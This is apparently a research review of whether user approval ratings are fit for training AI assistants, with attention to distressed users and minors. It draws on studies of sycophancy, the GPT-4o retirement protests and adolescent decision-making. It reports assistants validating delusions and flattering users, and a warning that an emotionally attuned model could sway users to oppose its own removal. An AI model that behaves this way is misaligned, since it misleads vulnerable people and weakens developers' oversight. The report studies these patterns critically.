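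About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, defined by acute crises or immediate dangers to safety. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have roughly 300,000 such conversations daily. The potential for distortion rose with the severity of the user's vulnerability, as did the share of risky conversations in which the user appeared to have been harmed. The instructions for the first screening include minors among the vulnerable, but the main results do not separate them from adults.

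Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing emphatically with a user's suggestion than by inventing facts, which it rarely did. The user then built a larger claim on that agreement. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports that chatbots in another analysis also frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. This matters for training because users who get the confirmation they ask for have an obvious reason to press thumbs up.

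### Approval above and below average

To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. The researchers compared this baseline with the ratings of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, and of those in which the user's words suggested that the distortion had happened.

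| Kind of distortion | Approval where the risk was present | Approval where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

The contrast in the last column partly reflects how the researchers identified each kind of harm. They often identified harmful actions by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs down. They identified distorted beliefs by signs that the user had accepted them, and some of those users thanked Claude for opening their eyes. So these figures do not show which kind of distortion did more damage.

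These records show which errors a developer can expect to learn about from ratings. Someone who sends an ex-partner a message written by Claude may get an angry reply within the hour and realise that the message sounded nothing like them. But a user may get no such correction after coming to believe that their relatives are spying on them, because they interpret whatever happens next as further proof. In the cases that Sharma and colleagues describe, people lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble over false beliefs, and most still expressed belief rather than regret.

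Events sometimes show a user that a belief is false. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes one such case, along with other ChatGPT users' accounts of delusions. But by then the user may have rated many responses positively, and a developer may already have trained a model on those ratings.

A developer who asked users for a second rating a week later would therefore catch some of the messages they regretted but miss most of the false beliefs. Yet misunderstanding is Bernheim and Rangel's strongest ground for setting a choice aside. Users are thus unlikely to withdraw the approval that most warrants exclusion, and someone else has to check whether their beliefs are true. That can be hard to do from a transcript. Some of the vulnerable users in the study described abuse at home, and a reviewer who treats every account of a controlling relative as a delusion will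 sometimes dismiss a true one.

The thumbs-down ratings are a reason to keep some feedback from distressed users. If a distressed user sends a message, regrets it and gives the conversation a thumbs down, that rating is good evidence that the advice was bad. A rule that excluded every rating from people in distress would discard that evidence along with misleading approval.

Sharma and colleagues are cautious about what the ratings show. Users rated whole conversations, not the risky replies within them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better replies. Rating was voluntary, so the users who did it may differ from those who did not. The researchers also compared types of conversation, not types of user, so their results do not show whether vulnerable users approve of risky replies more than others do.

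Timing may explain some of the extra approval of risky conversations. The share of positive ratings rose from 73% in December 2024 to about 83% the following summer and autumn, and risky conversations became more common after May 2025. Conversations from those later months would be rated positively about three percentage points more often than the overall average even if risk had no effect on users' ratings. The researchers report that the pattern held across subjects, but they do not describe checking whether it held within individual months.

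They also found that mental health conversations carried more risk in the months when they made up a larger share of all conversations, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. The positive correlation could mean that riskier replies attracted people who wanted to talk about their mental health, but any two quantities that rise over the same 14 months will be correlated. The researchers also point out that it could arise even if users disliked the riskier replies.

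### A reward model that neither helped nor hurt

Training doesn't rely on raw approval alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user asking the assistant to confirm a belief or make a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies.

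Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of these prompts, and a stronger Claude model judged whether each reply supported the distortion. The researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups. If the preference model tended to score disempowering replies higher or lower than others, the share of selected replies that were disempowering would rise or fall as the groups grew. That share hardly changed.

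This is better than one might expect from the users' ratings, and it suggests that other training signals can partly offset the influence of user approval. But the preference model did not reliably protect against disempowering answers. If the starting model tends to give such answers to a certain kind of message, training on the preference model's scores would probably not change that.

The published examples also raise doubts about what counts as disempowering. In one, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon and begs the assistant to "just decide for me". The first reply tells the user to stop, eat something, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The second also recommends food, but says the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The judge classed the first reply as disempowering. The preference model scored the first at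 0.84 and the second at −0.14. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, about 73% of raters would choose the first reply.

Those raters may well be right. The user understood what they were asking for, and being told to eat lunch is unlikely to do lasting harm. Sharma and colleagues say their judge was noisy and sometimes treated replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "you know best". They also accept that safety should come before empowerment when someone is in acute crisis. If the label covers both harmless directness and dangerous validation, a preference model could reward one and penalise the other while the overall rate stays flat.

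### How many users are in distress

Sharma and colleagues' figure of one in 300 is a share of conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for both weekly users and messages. The last column of the table applies the user estimates to 800 million weekly users, a figure Sharma and colleagues cite for ChatGPT in October 2025.

| Sign of distress or reliance | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
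|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap. The figure for suicidal messages is broader than the one for users because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. The estimates do not separate minors from adults.

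These shares help explain why an ordinary A/B test can miss harm to people in crisis. Among 100,000 test users, about 150 would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If all of them switched from approving of the model to disapproving, overall approval would fall by only 0.15 percentage points. OpenAI has since tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time. In everyday chats, it found no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This suggests that the summaries didn't make everyday chats worse, but it cannot show whether they helped anyone in danger.

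Because suicidal messages are rare, false alarms are also a bigger problem here than in the earlier example of a distress detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of suicidal messages and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. In a million messages, at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.05%, it would flag 450 correctly and 9,995 wrongly, so about 96% of the excluded ratings would come from messages that were not suicidal. Many of those would probably come from people discussing grief, illness or a friend's troubles.

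A broader definition of distress gives very different numbers. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Most people who ask for coping advice are not in crisis, and many may be able to judge the advice well. If a developer excluded all ratings of mental health conversations, instead of only those with signs of impaired understanding, it could discard the ratings of up to a third of its adult users on this subject.

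Replacing those ratings with expert judgement would still leave uncertainty, because experts disagree too. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to assess more than 1,800 replies to people in serious difficulty. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of their disagreement may be over how to balance comfort and candour, which users also disagree about.

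### The protests over losing GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. In late September, it confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had selected. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

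These users chose GPT-4o from a menu day after day and paid for access to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some built their own versions when they were about to lose it. By Bernheim's standard, these are real choices that took money and effort, and they deserve more deference than a thumbs up after a pleasant reply.

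The preference also lasted. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement, six months after the first removal. Wu did not follow individuals, so the peak does not prove that the same people kept the same view. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each.

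OpenAI said that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) objects that most of the 800 million people counted used the free service and could not select GPT-4o. Still, 0.1% of 800 million would be 800,000 people.

Attachment was only one of their reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. Of the 22,879 posts in Wu's larger collection that gave an explicit reason, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. The comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) are similarly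 mixed. A Japanese user had cried all morning, while an English-speaking user complained that the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

Many people were angry about how OpenAI had made the decision. One user in Lai's sample compared the company to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about rights (28% against 15%), but about equally likely to express grief. The movement's press release presents Lai's results as proof that the protest was mathematically predictable. However, Lai reports only an association, and the highest rate of rights claims, 52% among posts with the most coercive language, is based on 31 posts.

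On a protective reading, the users' devotion is a reason for concern. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the new model could do. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its removal. The model would then have partly created the preference, just as an assistant that reinforces a user's beliefs for weeks partly creates that user's approval.

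Evidence also suggests that GPT-4o served people in crisis badly. When OpenAI's clinicians compared the two models in difficult conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* reproduces a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not want its AI to reinforce delusions in mentally fragile users, though it generally wanted to treat adults as adults.

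The users say they knew what they were using and why they wanted it. The movement rejects the label of unhealthy attachment and describes GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" for people with disabilities or neurological differences. In its survey of 604 people, 75% said the model had increased their human connections and 1% said their social lives had got worse. Campaigners ran the survey while fighting to save the model, so the results are weak evidence about GPT-4o's users in general.

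One result still deserves a proper study. Of those who used the model as an accessibility aid, 79% said the automatic switching had made it harder or impossible to use, and the movement says these users often stayed away during crises to avoid being switched. If that is common, overriding distressed users' choice of model may drive some of them away when a good reply matters most.

The protective reading has a serious weakness, because grief does not show that the thing people lost was bad for them. People also grieve for good friends. If a company treats strong objections as symptoms of dependence, users have no way to object that the company will take seriously. OpenAI also had other motives. In January 2026 it cited low usage and improvements to newer models, and OpenAI (2026) added that retiring old models allowed it to focus on the ones most people use. It also faces lawsuits over ChatGPT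 and mental health, which it says a court has coordinated into a single proceeding in California.

The users' satisfaction is weak support for their reading. The people in Sharma and colleagues' study who had adopted false beliefs were satisfied too, and a preference can last for months because nothing has corrected it. A user who wanted GPT-4o for its prose had probably judged it well after months of use, but someone who relied on it in suicidal moods may not have known that clinicians rated its replies to suicidal people as worse. Neither Lai nor Wu could tell how many users were in that position. A developer could find out by showing attached users both models' replies to a crisis, asking which they would want in a crisis of their own, and following up after the switch.

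Until someone does that, there is no good reason to dismiss the whole group's preference. The protesters mostly asked for access to GPT-4o, not for influence over the next model. OpenAI refused them lasting access, but it says that feedback from paying users who missed GPT-4o directly influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. But a user who turns up the warmth on an ordinary day will still have it turned up during a crisis, and choosing a warm tone is not the same as asking the model to confirm every belief.

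## Experiments that compare what people choose with what they later endorse

Company records show what users approved of, but seldom what they thought of it a month later. Experiments can show this, because researchers can offer people a choice, follow them for weeks and offer it again. Economists did this first with social media, which many people say they use more than they would like. Since 2024, psychologists and computer scientists have run similar trials with chatbots.

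### One user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips, which the host then refills. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The paper uses this example to introduce a model of someone scrolling through a feed. An impulsive self reacts to each item. If the item appeals to it, the person continues to the next one without deliberating. Otherwise, a reflective self decides whether to stay on the feed.

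The model has four quantities. The average value of an item to the reflective self is v, and the value of whatever else the person could be doing is W. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The probability that an item hooks the impulsive self is p, which the researchers call "moreishness".

While the reflective self is interested, the person sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the person there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. So:

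expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero. The table uses invented values, with v = 1.6 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
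| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

The last two rows have visits of the same length, but one is worthless to the user and the other is the best in the table. A company that knows only how long people stay cannot tell them apart. If it raises p to lengthen visits, they will get steadily longer until p passes 0.75, when the user abruptly quits. The researchers suggest that this is why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

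Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content can also be better content. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.6 + 0.8p. The benefit rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.87. Visits get longer throughout, reaching more than 11 items.

The model applies to an assistant if we replace posts with replies. Flattery that keeps a conversation going after it has stopped being useful raises p, while advice that opens up a real question raises q. But the model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, which Infante and colleagues would dispute. It also assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts how visits will turn out. When p is 0.8, a user without that foresight would keep returning for visits of nine items, losing 1 on each visit. A child using an unfamiliar product could easily lack that foresight.

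### Limits that people set for themselves

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment to find out how much social media use people would prevent if they could (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). It involved about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists tested two treatments, described in the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), over successive three-week periods.

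Some participants received a function that let them set a daily time limit for each app on their phone, which they usually could not override immediately. People who had the function substantially reduced their use. Someone with no self-control problem would have little use for it, since they could simply put the phone down. In the other treatment, participants earned $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use during one three-week period. They learned about the payment three weeks in advance, so anyone who understood that using their phone now would strengthen the habit later had a reason to start cutting down early. The economists concluded that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

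"Digital Addiction" fits an economic model to its experimental results and estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. People's decisions to limit their own use are better evidence than a survey in which they regret their screen time, because setting a limit has consequences. This evidence fits Bernheim's standard, but the 31% figure depends on the model, which treats the plan people make in advance as the one to respect.

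On this estimate, the other 69% of use was not the result of a self-control problem, even though people commonly describe these products as addictive. A developer who dismissed all approval of an engaging assistant as compulsion would probably be wrong in most cases.

### Products that users wish did not exist

People can also choose something they don't endorse even when their self-control hasn't failed. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students, who had real money at stake. The experiments measured how much the students valued access to each platform under various conditions, including one in which other students would lose access too.

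Nearly all the users were willing to pay for access while others kept using the platforms. By the usual economic measure, which takes other people's use as given, the platforms therefore made students better off. But a student who leaves while everyone else stays misses what friends share. When the researchers included this harm to non-users, they found that the platforms made students worse off overall. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a summary by the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion, puts the share of users who were worse off at 60% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram.

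Suppose a student would pay $40 to keep TikTok while her friends use it, but would also pay $20 for nobody to use it. Both answers are sincere and neither is a mistake, because she is comparing having the app with being left out in the first case, and the world as it is with one where nobody uses TikTok in the second.

The problem is the question, which only lets the student choose within a situation she dislikes. She understands her options, so pruning would be the wrong response. Ratings of an assistant have the same limitation, as with the lonely 15-year-old who loves flattery because nobody else listens. The trap may be weaker for assistants, though, because a private conversation puts less pressure on other people to join in than a social network does.

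### Flattering advice about real quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people's judgement in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post about a quarrel. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the participants did not know this. They read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

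| Effect of the flattering reply | Imagined quarrels | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants who had read the flattering reply were also less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person (50%, compared with 75% of those who had read the critical reply). Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were more willing to come back for similar advice. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. Telling people that a machine had written the reply made them trust it less but did not make it less persuasive.

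These experiments show that people give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them, but they are weaker evidence that the agreement was unwarranted, because nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels. For their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the people who disliked being condemned may have had good reason. The researchers collected the ratings immediately afterwards, so the results don't show what participants thought of the advice a week later.

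In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems by adding a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives and following 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Participants either discussed personal dilemmas in 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics in which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

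By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, since a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the flattering group about 56% of the time. People with the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as before, and their mood over the three weeks was no better or worse.

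In session after session, participants with the flattering chatbot found it more helpful and felt better afterwards, and they increasingly felt that it understood them. OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but in this trial a rating collected in the third week would still have favoured flattery. The harm was to how participants felt about their friends, which ratings of the chatbot don't measure.

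In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. The researchers conclude that offering users a choice of styles won't be enough to prevent harm. But these participants chose after only three exchanges with each version, without being told what three weeks of flattery might do. Informed users might choose differently, and the researchers call for studies that test whether warnings change the choice.

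### Wanting a companion more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and the two do not always change together. A heavy smoker may crave cigarettes more each year while enjoying them less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

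The researchers altered the internal workings of one of Meta's Llama models so they could raise or lower its friendliness by measured amounts. At its friendliest, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user as a person, while at its least friendly it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned each participant one of five friendliness settings and either personal or political topics.

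In the first session, participants found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging over time and the colder ones more so. Yet users came to want the friendly versions more. They felt sadder when their conversations ended than users of the colder versions did, by about 6 points averaged over the month, and this gap widened. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health did not improve.

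Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overstate how much people will approve of a friendly model in the long run. This finding is the clearest experimental support for asking users again later. A developer could also have avoided much of the bias by asking about helpfulness instead of enjoyment, since participants rated the friendly versions as no more helpful than the cold ones, even on the first day. This would not work for flattery, since participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial also rated the flattering chatbot as more helpful.

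For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence. But some people would show that combination with any version, if only because ratings fluctuate. Using a friendly version instead of a cold one led to an estimated one extra case for every 23 people, or about 4 percentage points. For friendly versions combined with personal topics, the estimate was one extra case for every 11 people. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, which might reflect dependence or just the ordinary feeling of something ending.

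Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a moderately friendly setting, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be friendlier. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the setting with the strongest effects.

### Does heavy use do harm?

For the MIT and OpenAI study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

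Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so some people might have talked to ChatGPT more because their month was going badly. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the participants would have been better off without one.

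The differences between the assigned groups are more informative. People spent the most time with the expressive voice, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, yet for a given amount of use they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text users. That comparison adjusts for time spent, which the voice itself affected, and adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can distort its estimated effect. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the extra minutes could have come from a higher q or a higher p.

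Other trials have found benefits or no cause for concern. In a week-long study reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it would help. If people undervalue a comforting conversation in advance, they may refuse one that would benefit them, so their refusals deserve as much suspicion as their approval. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

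### Raters who contradict themselves

The paid raters developers often rely on are also ordinary adults, and their approval can be unstable even over a short period. Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same person gave to very similar material in two public datasets. In one dataset, 20% of these pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and in the other 36% did. One rater saw the same exchange of hellos three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for instructions on overriding a reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version.

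Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed many majority verdicts because inconsistent raters were also more lenient. Raters who were more consistent than average rated the prompts about 13 points more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. But the scale could explain part of this link. A rater who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency will tend to keep strict raters whether or not they judge better. The researchers have not tested whether filtering improves a reward model.

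They also tried to predict who would be inconsistent from raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural characteristics, and found almost no connection, at least among the adults in these datasets. A developer who wants to remove unstable judgements therefore has to test the judgements themselves rather than relying on the group a rater belongs to.

### Is the gap larger for vulnerable users?

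The evidence so far concerns ordinary adults, like most of the users who approved of the flattering GPT-4o update. The gap between what people choose and what they later endorse is therefore a reason to distrust everyone's ratings, and its existence alone cannot justify treating vulnerable users' ratings differently.

Suppose all 1,000 users of an assistant rate a validating reply two points higher than it deserves, and 20 of them are vulnerable. Excluding those 20 would leave the average two points too high and remove the developer's only information about what suits them. Subtracting two points from every rating would work better. Treating the vulnerable users separately makes sense if they overrate the reply by more than other users do, say by five points, or if their error does harm before it can be corrected.

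The trials' findings on the size of the gap offer little support for treating minors and distressed users separately. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery did not have more effect on people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that most personal traits made little difference. In Fang and colleagues' study, people who became attached easily tended to end up lonelier, but this came from an exploratory analysis.

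These checks could easily have missed people in crisis. Comparing effects between subgroups takes far more participants than measuring an average effect, and people with weak social ties are not necessarily in crisis. At OpenAI's estimated rate of suicidal planning or intent, a sample of 1,364 would include about two such users.

There is even less evidence for minors. The four large chatbot trials all recruited adults, and no randomised trial with adolescents seems to have appeared in 2026. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (September 2026) analysed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and described how they can come to take their problems first to a companion that is always available. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how far teenagers' approval departs from their interests.

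Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, came closer with an experiment on 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents. Each participant read two conversations in which a chatbot advised a pupil whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always be there. In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI has no feelings. The adolescents more often preferred the caring version. Those who did had more stress and anxiety, and poorer relationships with family and friends, than those who preferred the plainer version or liked both.

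This suggests that training a model on distressed teenagers' choices would make it more likely to declare affection. It does not show that their choices would be mistaken, because the participants read a conversation that someone else had supposedly had, and nobody followed up with them afterwards. A child with few friends may get more out of warmth, just as the person in an anxiety attack got more relief from the validating reply.

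A stronger reason to treat vulnerable users separately is that they may have less chance to correct the error. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, most of the friendly versions' extra appeal wore off over 20 sessions, but someone deciding tonight whether to stop taking their medication will not have 20 sessions before acting. The adults in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used limits once they had them, but they were only partly aware of their problem, and a 12-year-old may be less aware.

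Researchers could measure how often people's first choices differ from what they later endorse, using everyday topics to keep the risk low. They could let teenagers and adults try a candid and a flattering assistant, use the one they prefer for a month, then choose again after reviewing the advice they had followed. If teenagers changed their minds more often than adults, their initial preferences would deserve less weight. If teenagers changed their minds less often, researchers would still need to check how the advice had turned out, because people who hadn't noticed a mistake would also keep their first choice.

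## Studies of judgement in minors, patients and those who decide for them

Researchers have not yet run such a trial with teenagers, but doctors and courts have long had to decide whose judgement to accept, and psychologists have studied the question for more than forty years. Most of their studies concern medical treatment. Some test whether children and patients can understand and weigh a decision, and others test the people who would decide for them, which matters to any developer who plans to replace a user's rating with someone else's.

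### Children's understanding of treatment

Researchers usually break decision-making capacity down into four abilities. *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* (Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues, 2017) lists them from least to most demanding. A person must be able to express a choice, understand the information, reason about risks and benefits, and appreciate what the information means for them personally. Someone may know that a drug can cause seizures, and reason sensibly about that risk, without grasping that they could have one.

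In 1982, the psychologists Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell tested 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 or 21 against four legal standards of competence. *Child's assent in research* gives one of their questions, "What happens if a person is taking insulin and misses one injection?" The 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds were worse at understanding the treatments and reasoning about them, but their preferences were as reasonable as those of the older groups. Weithorn and Campbell concluded that even 9-year-olds could take a meaningful part in decisions about their own care.

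The 9-year-olds' results are a problem for a developer who plans to test whether children understood the replies they rated. A child may pick the better reply but explain it poorly, so a comprehension test would exclude some good ratings.

Later research put the threshold for understanding slightly above 9. Hein and colleagues assessed patients aged 6 to 18 with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool, a structured interview that doctors use with adults. Children over 11.2 years were generally competent to decide whether to join clinical research, and children under 9.6 generally were not. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* uses these findings to argue for consent from age 12, but says that researchers still need to validate a cut-off score for such a test.

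The threshold also depends on the decision. In 1991, Abramovitch and colleagues found that most children as young as 5 could understand what they would be doing in a simple study if someone explained it clearly. Standing trial is much harder. In a study described by the MacArthur Foundation, 14- and 15-year-olds were worse than 16- and 17-year-olds at understanding the purpose of a trial, helping a lawyer and applying information to their own case. The 16- and 17-year-olds did as well as adults aged 18 to 24. A 14-year-old may therefore reason as well as an adult about insulin but less well about a plea.

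### Self-control matures later than reasoning

These studies mostly questioned calm children. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) compared calm reasoning with self-restraint in more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries (*Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*).

To measure reasoning, the researchers had participants repeat digits backwards, hold items in memory and produce as many words as they could in a minute. To measure self-restraint, which the researchers call psychosocial maturity, they asked how far participants resisted pressure from friends and whether they would wait for a larger sum of money. They also recorded how quickly participants learned to avoid decks that led to losses in a card game, and how long they paused before their first move in a puzzle.

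Reasoning scores rose steeply from age 10 to about 16 and changed little after that, while self-restraint kept improving through the twenties. An earlier study by Steinberg, reported by Medical Xpress (2009), found the same pattern, with people aged 18 to 21 still less mature than those aged 26 and over. If weak self-restraint were enough to discount someone's rating, a developer would have to discount university students' ratings too.

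Reasoning developed with age in much the same way in every country except Jordan, but the pattern for self-restraint varied far more. Self-restraint levelled off in the twenties in the United States, declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia, and showed no significant relation to age in Jordan or Kenya. An age limit based on American teenagers may therefore be a poor fit for a worldwide product. The samples came from cities, and each person took the tests only once, so some of the differences between age groups could be due to generation rather than age.

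Another limitation is that the tests show who tends to be impulsive, but not how teenagers make decisions when distressed, such as just after a quarrel with a friend. Participants took the tests one at a time, in a two-hour session with a member of staff.

Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues illustrate the gap with a patient, Elsa, who has had diabetes since she was 4 and could adjust her own insulin pump skilfully at 10. At 12 she moved to secondary school, hid her illness from her friends and stopped injecting insulin at lunch. She was always friendly at the clinic and promised to do better, but she ended up in intensive care at 14 and again at 16. She still understood how diabetes works, but she made worse decisions in the school canteen than in the doctor's office.

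*The mature minor* uses this kind of evidence against laws that let capable teenagers consent to treatment. It argues that minors over 14 can foresee the consequences of their choices but tend to give too much weight to short-term benefits, which is the weakness most likely to distort a thumbs-up rating.

Age is also an imprecise guide to any one teenager's maturity. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 children from early to late adolescence and estimated their ages from tests of impulse control, risky decisions and emotional processing. The estimates were usually within ten months of the true age, but they correlated with it at only 0.71. Boys in advanced puberty were less mature than others of the same age, with weaker impulse control and more risk-taking. A developer who judged maturity by how old a boy looked would have overestimated theirs.

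### Is rating a chatbot a calm decision or a heated one?

Icenogle and colleagues suggest two legal age boundaries instead of one. The first, at about 16, would cover decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion. The second, at 18 or later, would cover decisions in which immaturity may impair judgement.

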